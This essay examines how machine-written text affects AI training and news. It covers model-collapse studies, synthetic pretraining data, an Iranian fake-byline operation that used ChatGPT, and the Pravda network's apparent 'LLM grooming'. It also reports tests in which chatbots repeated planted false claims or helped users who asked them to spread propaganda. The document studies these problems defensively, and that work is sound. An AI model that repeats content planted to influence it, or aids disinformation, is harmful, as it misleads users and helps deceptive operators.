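| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

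The proof depends on strong assumptions. The true relationship has to be linear, and the inputs have to be uncorrelated and equally variable. Every round reuses the same inputs, adds the same number of examples and has the same amount of noise. The number of examples must also exceed the number of inputs by at least two.

The assumption I doubt most for news is that errors are random and tend to cancel out. Models that learned from similar text could easily share a bias. Suppose every model adds the same bias b to the values it generates. After ten rounds, the result is off by 9b with replacement and by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 1.9b, with accumulation. But this sum has no upper limit, so the error would keep growing slowly even with accumulation.

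The amount of synthetic text may matter too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which accumulating data seemed to fail, but only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had built up so far.

### Can 1% do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, a model can eventually stop improving as the training set grows. In their linear regression, when there are many more examples than inputs,

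test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the noise, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data differs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

If σ² and c² are both 1, that second term is 0.0001 when 1% of the data is synthetic, and the first term doesn't get that small until there are 10,000 examples for each input. At 10%, the second term is 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples per input. At 35%, the estimated share of AI-generated or AI-assisted sites among new websites in 2025, it is about 0.12. So a trace of synthetic data may limit improvement too slightly for anyone to notice, while a large share of poor synthetic data could be a real obstacle. If the synthetic data matches the real data closely, c² is small and even a large share does little damage.

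They also tested GPT-2 models on children's stories. A model with 124 million weights improved more slowly when a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, and the researchers expected it to stop improving eventually. Larger models, with up to 204 million weights, did worse than the smaller one when trained on very large amounts of purely synthetic text.

These results don't contradict the accumulation result, although both papers discuss "model collapse". A model's error can stay below a limit over successive generations and still stop falling as the training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any increase in error is collapse. Others require error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of things that the original data never contained. They argue that the language experiment in *Nature*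 produced things absent from the original data, but showed neither unlimited growth in error nor the loss of rare cases.

Schaeffer and co-authors forecast that synthetic text on the web won't make future models useless, because human text remains available and developers keep improving their filters. But they expect models to lose some rare data, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and one of the co-authors, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so this is not an independent assessment of the dispute.

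Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the OPT-125m experiment with varying amounts of new human text in each round. This time the models wrote without prompts, so no human text got in that way. The first model had a perplexity of 47.

| New human text in each round | Perplexity after ten rounds | Share of rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
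| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

A little human text therefore greatly reduces the decline, but even 50% human text doesn't preserve every rare word. Nobody has settled how much human text a large model needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small fixed share of real data can be too little.

Filtering synthetic text can also make the loss of rare words worse. In another of Le's tests, which used a simple model that counts three-word sequences, a filter kept the synthetic text that seemed most likely when compared with a set of human text. After twelve rounds, at most 2% of the rare words were left, compared with 18% to 20% when Le kept a random half. Quality filters for web text may remove unusual names and places in a similar way.

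### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also use synthetic text on purpose. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta had a model from the French company Mistral rewrite web pages, either in clear prose or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from keywords. They then trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on these texts, on ordinary web pages or on mixtures of the two, using as many as 200 billion tokens.

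With large training sets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages, and training on textbook chapters alone gave clearly worse results. Rewrites by a model with 8 billion weights were better training material than those by a model with 3 billion, but rewrites by a 70-billion model were no better than those by the 8-billion one.

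This study is the best evidence here that synthetic text can help at a realistic scale. Its largest model was 24 times the size of OPT-125m, though far smaller than the leading commercial models. The ordinary pages came from unfiltered Common Crawl, so part of the benefit probably came from cleaning up messy pages. A developer who already filters carefully might gain less. The study also covers only one round of training and measures how well models predict text, not whether they get facts right.

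A model can also score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked rewritten web text for test questions. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents (0.057%) shared a ten-token sequence with a test question.

A developer who generates synthetic text knows which page each rewrite came from and can trace an error back to its source. The developer can also limit rewrites to 30% of the corpus, cap the number per page and discard a bad batch. Software can often check maths answers and computer code as well. These controls don't guarantee accuracy, and Kang and colleagues applied only light, rule-based filters to their rewrites.

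A site that rewrites other outlets' news does much what the Mistral model does, so its text might help a model predict ordinary prose. But the site's owner decides how many rewrites to publish, usually with advertising income in mind. The corpus builder doesn't know which articles share a source, and no software can tell whether a quotation from a council meeting was invented without a recording or transcript.

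Ordinary filters don't make up for this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of computer-generated nonsense in the FineWeb corpus, whose language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Choosing sites more carefully may help, since *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) attributes about four-fifths of the growth in AI pages to poorly connected sites on the edge of the web.

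### Lost variety in news

No published experiment seems to have trained successive models on machine-written news. The closest study is Trhlik and Stenetorp's *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024), which measured the kind of text such an experiment might use. Nine models wrote 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, showed a consistent political bias.

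They didn't train any new models on these articles, so their result doesn't show that the bias would grow. But a consistent bias doesn't cancel out as articles accumulate. A general measure such as perplexity may not reveal it, so researchers would need to test for it directly, as *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does for social bias in models that train repeatedly on synthetic biographies.

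News could also lose variety in whom it quotes. If a model's council stories usually quote the mayor and rarely quote a tenant, a later model trained on those stories will have even fewer examples of tenants being quoted. This is an inference from the rare-word experiments, which used books, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, not news.

### Repeated and outdated facts

The newspaper audit found factual errors in a much larger share of AI-labelled articles than of human-labelled ones. Later models may plausibly learn and repeat these errors, but this is an inference.

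*ForTIFAI* (2025) explains how a small mistake can grow. A language model can't delete a wrong word, so it continues with text that fits the mistake. If it invents a library patron in Alder Falls, it may then quote her and add a councillor's response. The mistake is harder to spot because the result is coherent, and the next model trains on the whole exchange.

Repetition makes this worse. Le cites earlier research showing that models learn facts in proportion to how often they see them. Suppose the Alder Falls newspaper first reports the vote as 5–2, and ten sites rewrite the article before the newspaper corrects it to 4–3. A corpus then contains one page with the right vote and ten with the wrong one. If a model learned only from these eleven pages, it would minimise its loss by giving 5–2 a probability of 10/11, or 91%. A real model also learns from other text, but that text may not mention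 this vote.

A fact can also be copied correctly and still become wrong. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster they changed, the more outdated answers the models gave. In Le's theory, the share of facts that a long sequence of models gets right settles at

share right = f / (1 − (1 − f)k(1 − u))

where f is the share of facts that new human text supplies in each round, k the share of the others that copying preserves, and u the share that changes. If f is 30% and k is 95%, the models would get 90% of facts right in a world where nothing changed. If 10% of the facts changed in each round, they would get only 75% right. News is full of facts like these. When the Alder Falls library reopens after its year of repairs, the old rewrites will still describe it as closed.

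### False independence

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they got their information separately. Suppose five outlets all report that the council voted to close the library. Each is right 80% of the time on such questions, and without the reports the chances would be even. One report makes the odds 4 to 1 that the vote happened. If all five outlets checked for themselves, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them rewrote the fifth's report, the odds are still 4 to 1.

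An attentive reader might notice that all five articles contain the same quotation and name no other source, but pretraining has no step that checks for this. Each article that survives deduplication adds to the training signal, whether or not its publisher spoke to anyone. Different wording doesn't show that the articles were reported separately, because a rewrite can change every sentence without adding any information. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a fixed model rewrites text repeatedly, the variety of its sentences doesn't have to fall and can even increase.

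The newspaper audit found thousands of articles that closely resembled others, with more AI text among the looser variants than among near-exact copies. So there is evidence of machine-written near-copies in news, but not of their effect on the claims a model outputs as true.

| Possible harm | Measured in news text | Inferred from other research |
|---|---|---|
| Lost variety | Consistent political bias in articles by instruction-trained models | Later models lose rare names, subjects and views |
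| Repeated errors | More factual errors in AI-labelled articles | Later models learn the errors, especially frequent ones |
| False independence | Many near-copies, some of them machine-written | Later models become too confident in a claim with one source |

### Whether current models show harm

Current models show no sign of general collapse. They are far more capable than the models of 2022, even though the amount of AI text on the web has grown since then. This is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions, but we can infer little from it about local news. Better training methods and more computing power could easily hide a loss of rare facts, and a model that solves hard maths problems may still give the wrong vote count for Alder Falls.

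A wrong answer about Alder Falls would also not prove that machine-written news caused the error. The training data might not have included any articles about the vote, or the error might have come from a human reporter's article.

A researcher could separate these causes by training two copies of the same model, one on a corpus that includes machine-written news and the other on a corpus with the same amount of human-written news instead. A small version would be affordable. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a similar experiment in medicine that trained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports over four generations and varied the share of real reports from none to 75%.

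A news version of these experiments could train models on stories about council meetings and check the names, votes and quotations in their output against the official minutes. To test whether a model treats rewrites of one report as independent confirmation, a researcher could add ten rewrites of a false report to one training corpus and a single copy to another, then measure how much more confidently the model trained on the rewrites repeats the claim.

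## Articles planted to influence readers and AI models

Most publishers of the machine-written articles described so far wanted to save or earn money. Other people use such articles to promote a political cause while hiding their identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a group of ChatGPT users, apparently in Iran, who placed almost 100 articles in real outlets under seven false names. OpenAI called the operation Bogus Bylines and banned the accounts.

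### Seven invented journalists

The invented authors were Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams. Mina reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) that most had biographies as American freelance writers and several had matching social media profiles. An editor who looked up Hoskins could have found accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A closer look might have exposed him, because the platforms' own information about the accounts pointed to Iran. Meta removed his Instagram account in August. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

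The operators asked ChatGPT to compare an English draft with a particular outlet's submission guidelines. It suggested changes, which they could approve before asking for a covering email to the editor. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it for internal reports and for batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. The articles OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and most were about the war between the United States and Iran.

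It is unclear how much of the articles ChatGPT wrote. The Washington Post called them AI-generated, but Antoniuk describes the operators using ChatGPT to improve long articles, so some may combine human and machine writing or be human writing that ChatGPT edited. Either way, readers were wrong about who wrote them. Mina points out that the arguments could still be legitimate criticism of American policy.

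In 2024 OpenAI had banned another group of Iranian accounts, whose articles ran on five websites (*Operation “STORM-2035”*, 2024). Microsoft had already exposed some of those sites. The newer operators instead got other people's publications to carry their work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI made this possible by helping them write English that looked authentic to editors. He told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). OpenAI, however, found that the methods closely resembled those of operations before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

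OpenAI judged that the activity resembled "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", but it could not identify the company or its client, and it did not blame the Iranian government. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran and their users wrote mostly in Persian, which is fairly good evidence of location but doesn't show who paid for the campaign.

### How many outlets, and how many readers

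Reports disagree about the number of outlets. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's count of "roughly a dozen", and Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* gives 12. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the Washington Post reported at least 20, also citing OpenAI. The Post may have counted papers that received a column through a syndicator, or OpenAI may have given it a newer figure. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI didn't name the outlets. "Roughly a dozen" is the safer number because OpenAI published it. Newsroom America also describes the outlets as American, although one of them, Middle East Monitor, is based in Britain.

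Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors, more than a fifth of the total. One outlet in the operation had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower count is weak evidence of how many people read any article. According to Johnson, many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

OpenAI still rated the operation's impact at 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, on which most operations score 1 or 2. It seems to have given a lot of weight to where the articles appeared. That is reasonable, because a newspaper column reaches people who would never follow an unknown account on X, but publication there isn't evidence that the columns changed anyone's mind.

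### A column in a Florida weekly

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, ran a column by Hoskins on what the Iran war would cost Americans. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026) relays the Post's account of how the column came to be published there.

The column came from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent the Star material for years. David Adlerstein, the Star's publisher, seldom used it because the area is strongly Republican. He ran Hoskins's column because it seemed thoughtful and avoided the kind of harsh attack on President Trump that would have put off many of his readers. He saw no need to check the author's identity because he already knew PeaceVoice.

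Adlerstein's trust in PeaceVoice was reasonable, but PeaceVoice's record showed only that it was a real organisation with a consistent outlook. It did not show whether anyone there had spoken to Hoskins. Each organisation could assume that the other had done, or would do, the necessary checking.

PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI, and its founding director, Tom Hastings, said it had tightened the policy after OpenAI contacted him. The stricter policy may help, but someone who lies about his name will presumably also lie about using ChatGPT. Requiring PeaceVoice to speak to every new author would have addressed the deception more directly.

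Another clue was the author's portrait, which OpenAI's online verification tool identified as made with the company's technology. A real writer might also use an AI-generated portrait, but an editor who had uploaded the picture to the tool would have had good reason to ask for a call.

At Daily Kos, a progressive American site, Hoskins posted in the community section, where staff don't review articles before publication. The section's rules prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not." His posts were still up when NPR published its report, but Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor later told the Post that they had removed the false authors' articles and were reviewing their procedures. Daily Kos's founder, Markos Moulitsas, worried about the effect on honest members, who already accuse one another of being bots when they disagree.

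### When one byline leads to the next

Outside readers and busy editors searching for a writer's name may not know the difference between a community post on Daily Kos and a staff article, so both can look like evidence of a career. In Canada, one publication likewise served as a credential for the next when Policy Options accepted Daniel Robson, a writer who was apparently invented.

Unlike freelancers who deceive editors for fees, Robson probably wasn't after money. His defence of the Moroccan state suggests a political purpose but doesn't show that anyone in Morocco commissioned it.

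A false author needs only one careless editor to begin with. If each editor accepts the author with probability a, then

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

after n independent pitches. With an invented acceptance rate of 5%, 20 pitches would give a 64% chance of a first byline, and 50 pitches a 92% chance. If that byline raised the rate to 15%, the next 20 pitches would produce three more on average. The later editors would know no more about who the author was than the first one did. They would only have inherited the first editor's mistake.

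Companies can benefit from this too. Tobitt describes "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", a supposed art therapist presented as the resident expert of a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Forbes, Vice, Glamour and other outlets quoted her more than 30 times in recent months. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, removed her profile after her details proved false. A reporter who searched for her name before then would have found plenty of earlier quotations.

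An editor can use a writer's previous byline to find someone who has dealt with the writer. When Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist, he searched for the columnist's name and a company listed on the résumé. He found an editor who had received a fake article from the same person and discovered the deception before publishing it. Edwards had already run the column, but other editors could make the same check before publishing.

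### The Pravda network

The people behind Bogus Bylines wanted established outlets to publish their articles. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, instead publishes an enormous amount of material on its own sites, which seem to have few readers. The sites mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. They have no connection with the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024.

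In March 2025 NewsGuard counted about 150 sites, aimed at 49 countries. It cited an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, of 3.6 million articles a year, or almost 10,000 a day. Yet one of the main English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

The American Sunlight Project suggested that the network's real audience might be language models. It called this "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of material so that models will absorb or retrieve it. This would explain why the network keeps producing pages that hardly anyone visits, but so would a wish to appear in search results or to impress its funders. The Russian operatives in OpenAI's October report took credit for events they hadn't caused, so the network's operators might also cite a large article count when reporting their progress.

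### Two tests with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots that same month, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, which produced 450 answers. In the "innocent" prompts, NewsGuard asked neutrally whether the claim was true. In the "leading" prompts it assumed the claim was true, and in the "malign" prompts it posed as someone who wanted help spreading it.

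About 33% of the chatbots' answers repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% avoided answering. One prompt asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, the social network owned by Trump's media company. Zelensky hadn't banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review with *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with some of NewsGuard's examples and prompts of their own. These covered both well-known claims, such as the one about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and very specific ones, such as a supposed NATO facility in a particular Ukrainian town. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim.

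| Test | Chatbots | Repeated a false claim | Referred to the network's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | 33% | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 5% | 8% |

The figures in the last column differ much less than those in the column before it. NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in 56 of the 450 chatbot answers it checked, or about 12%, which isn't far from 8%. The answers with links can't account for most of the 151 that repeated a false claim. The network copies claims that appear elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up many of them from other websites or from the wording of the question.

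Alyukov and co-authors found that the references were concentrated in questions that reliable outlets had barely covered, and that most of the answers warned users about the source. They attributed the references to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, rather than to successful grooming.

Suppose a chatbot searches for the laboratory claim and finds 900 pages from reliable outlets and 100 from the network. Even a search that ignored quality would return mostly reliable pages. If the chatbot then searches for the supposed NATO facility and finds only five pages, all from the network, ranking them differently won't help. It can still decline to answer or warn the user.

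The data-void explanation doesn't rule out grooming, however. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps, whether or not its owners intended to. Someone trying to influence chatbots would do best to choose subjects that nobody else covers. The study is good evidence that the network hadn't broadly changed chatbots' answers, but it can't establish what the owners intended.

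### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

A test's overall rate is an average over the kinds of prompts in it:

overall rate = (neutral share × neutral rate) + (leading share × leading rate) + (malign share × malign rate)

Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral prompts, 25% of its answers to leading ones and 70% of its answers to malign ones. (These rates are invented.) A test with equal numbers of each would find false claims in 33% of answers. A test of the same chatbot with 95% neutral, 4% leading and 1% malign prompts would find them in about 6%.

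The two mixes measure different things, and neither is wrong. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed to prevent misuse, but it hasn't misled the user, who knows what the text is for. Someone who innocently asks whether Zelensky banned Truth Social may believe a false answer. Reporting the three rates separately would be clearer than combining them in a headline.

The choice of claims affects the results as much as the wording of the prompts. NewsGuard tested only claims from the network, so its 33% is not an estimate of how often chatbots give false answers about Ukraine in general. The two teams also tested different chatbots and may have judged borderline answers differently, so the prompts probably don't explain the whole gap.

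The wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite sources linked to the Russian state, according to a 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group in London. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions in five languages. The chatbots cited such sources in about a tenth of their answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of their answers to malicious ones. Even the neutral rate is high enough to matter, though a chatbot can cite a Russian source without repeating a falsehood.

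Refusals can also distort comparisons over time. In a broader audit of false news claims, NewsGuard found that the share chatbots repeated nearly doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. But the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Counting only the questions they answered, the rate rose less, from 26% to 35%.

Companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the rates don't describe the chatbots of December 2026. A useful retest would try the same claims on current models, publish every prompt and report results separately for each kind of prompt.

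### Influence through retrieval and through training

A link to a Pravda article is fairly direct evidence of retrieval, because the chatbot's software found that page while answering. Both studies therefore show that the network can reach users this way, at least on some subjects. The problem is also easier to fix, because if the developer blocks the site, the next answer can't draw on it.

Evidence of influence through training is much weaker. A chatbot's false answer without a link could come from pretraining, a retrieved page that the chatbot didn't cite, or a user's leading question. Researchers could separate these causes by asking a model the same neutral questions with search on and off. Claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended would be a useful control, because the model could learn of them only through retrieval or the prompt.

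The network's output is small compared with a whole training corpus. At 500 tokens an article, 3.6 million articles would come to 1.8 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 15 trillion in the first version of FineWeb. But its share of the text on a particular subject matters more, as with rare names in the training experiments. If nobody else has written about a supposed NATO facility, the network's articles could be a model's only source on it.

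Translation makes the copies harder to remove. A Finnish translation shares almost no word sequences with the English version, so ordinary deduplication will miss it. The network's claims may also reach a corpus through Wikipedia. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found almost 2,000 links to the network's sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A Wikipedia sentence that cites one of these sites can enter a corpus even if the corpus excludes every Pravda site.

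Research on poisoned training data has shown that a small amount of planted text can change a model's behaviour. The Pravda network could therefore plausibly influence models through their training data, but this research doesn't show that it has.

The Bogus Bylines articles are too few to have much effect on a large model overall. They could have more effect on chatbots that search the web, because a search system that treats established outlets as reliable would have no basis for rejecting a column in the Port St. Joe Star. Deleting the column from the newspaper's site does not stop a chatbot from finding a copy elsewhere.

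### What disclosure rules can and can't do

Disclosure rules work best on people who would rather comply than risk being caught. The operators of Bogus Bylines had already invented names, biographies and locations, so they would have lied in an AI declaration too. They were also hard to punish. They used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on accessing ChatGPT from Iran.

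Even an honest label, such as "ChatGPT helped to edit this column", wouldn't have told the Star's readers that the author didn't exist. The same label would have been true of many law-abiding contributors' columns. Under the EU's exemption, the column might not have needed a label at all if the editors reviewed it and took responsibility for it.

The Russian operation in OpenAI's report is an even harder case for AI labels. Its operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, and employed local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The researchers wrote most of the center's original material, so an AI label wouldn't have applied to that work, and a "no AI used" label would have been accurate.

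Rules can still make honest intermediaries more careful. A syndicator could tell newspapers whether it has spoken to the author, confirmed the author's identity and asked who paid for the work. PeaceVoice could make these checks once on behalf of all the papers that take its columns, which would be much less work than having each small newsroom investigate. If it gave a false assurance, the newspapers would know whom to hold responsible.

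### Checking authors and ranking sources

Calls and independent checks can expose invented freelancers, and they might also have exposed Hoskins. But an operation with money could hire a fluent speaker to answer an editor's questions.

A familiar writing style is weak evidence of who is writing. Mina describes an Anthropic investigation, published in September 2026, in which someone gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator then used the imitations in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, didn't know they were talking to an impersonator.

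Identity checks have limits even when they work. The Social Research Center's employees were real people and could have shown their passports, so an editor would also have needed to ask who ran and funded the center. Some writers also may have good reason to hide their names, such as one who criticises the Iranian government. A newspaper could confirm her identity privately and publish her under a pseudonym, but it should tell readers it has done so. She would also have to trust the paper to keep her details safe.

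Developers can rank the Pravda sites lower in retrieval and exclude them from training data, even if the owners label nothing. They need to update their list of sites regularly because new domains are cheap, and they should publish their criteria so that a small or unpopular outlet can challenge a mistake. These measures would do little against the column in the Star, because ranking the whole newspaper lower would also hide its reporting on Gulf County. A chatbot could instead treat a guest column as evidence of what one person argued, and look for separate reporting before repeating its factual claims. If it finds only pages from a single network, it can tell the user that it found no independent confirmation.
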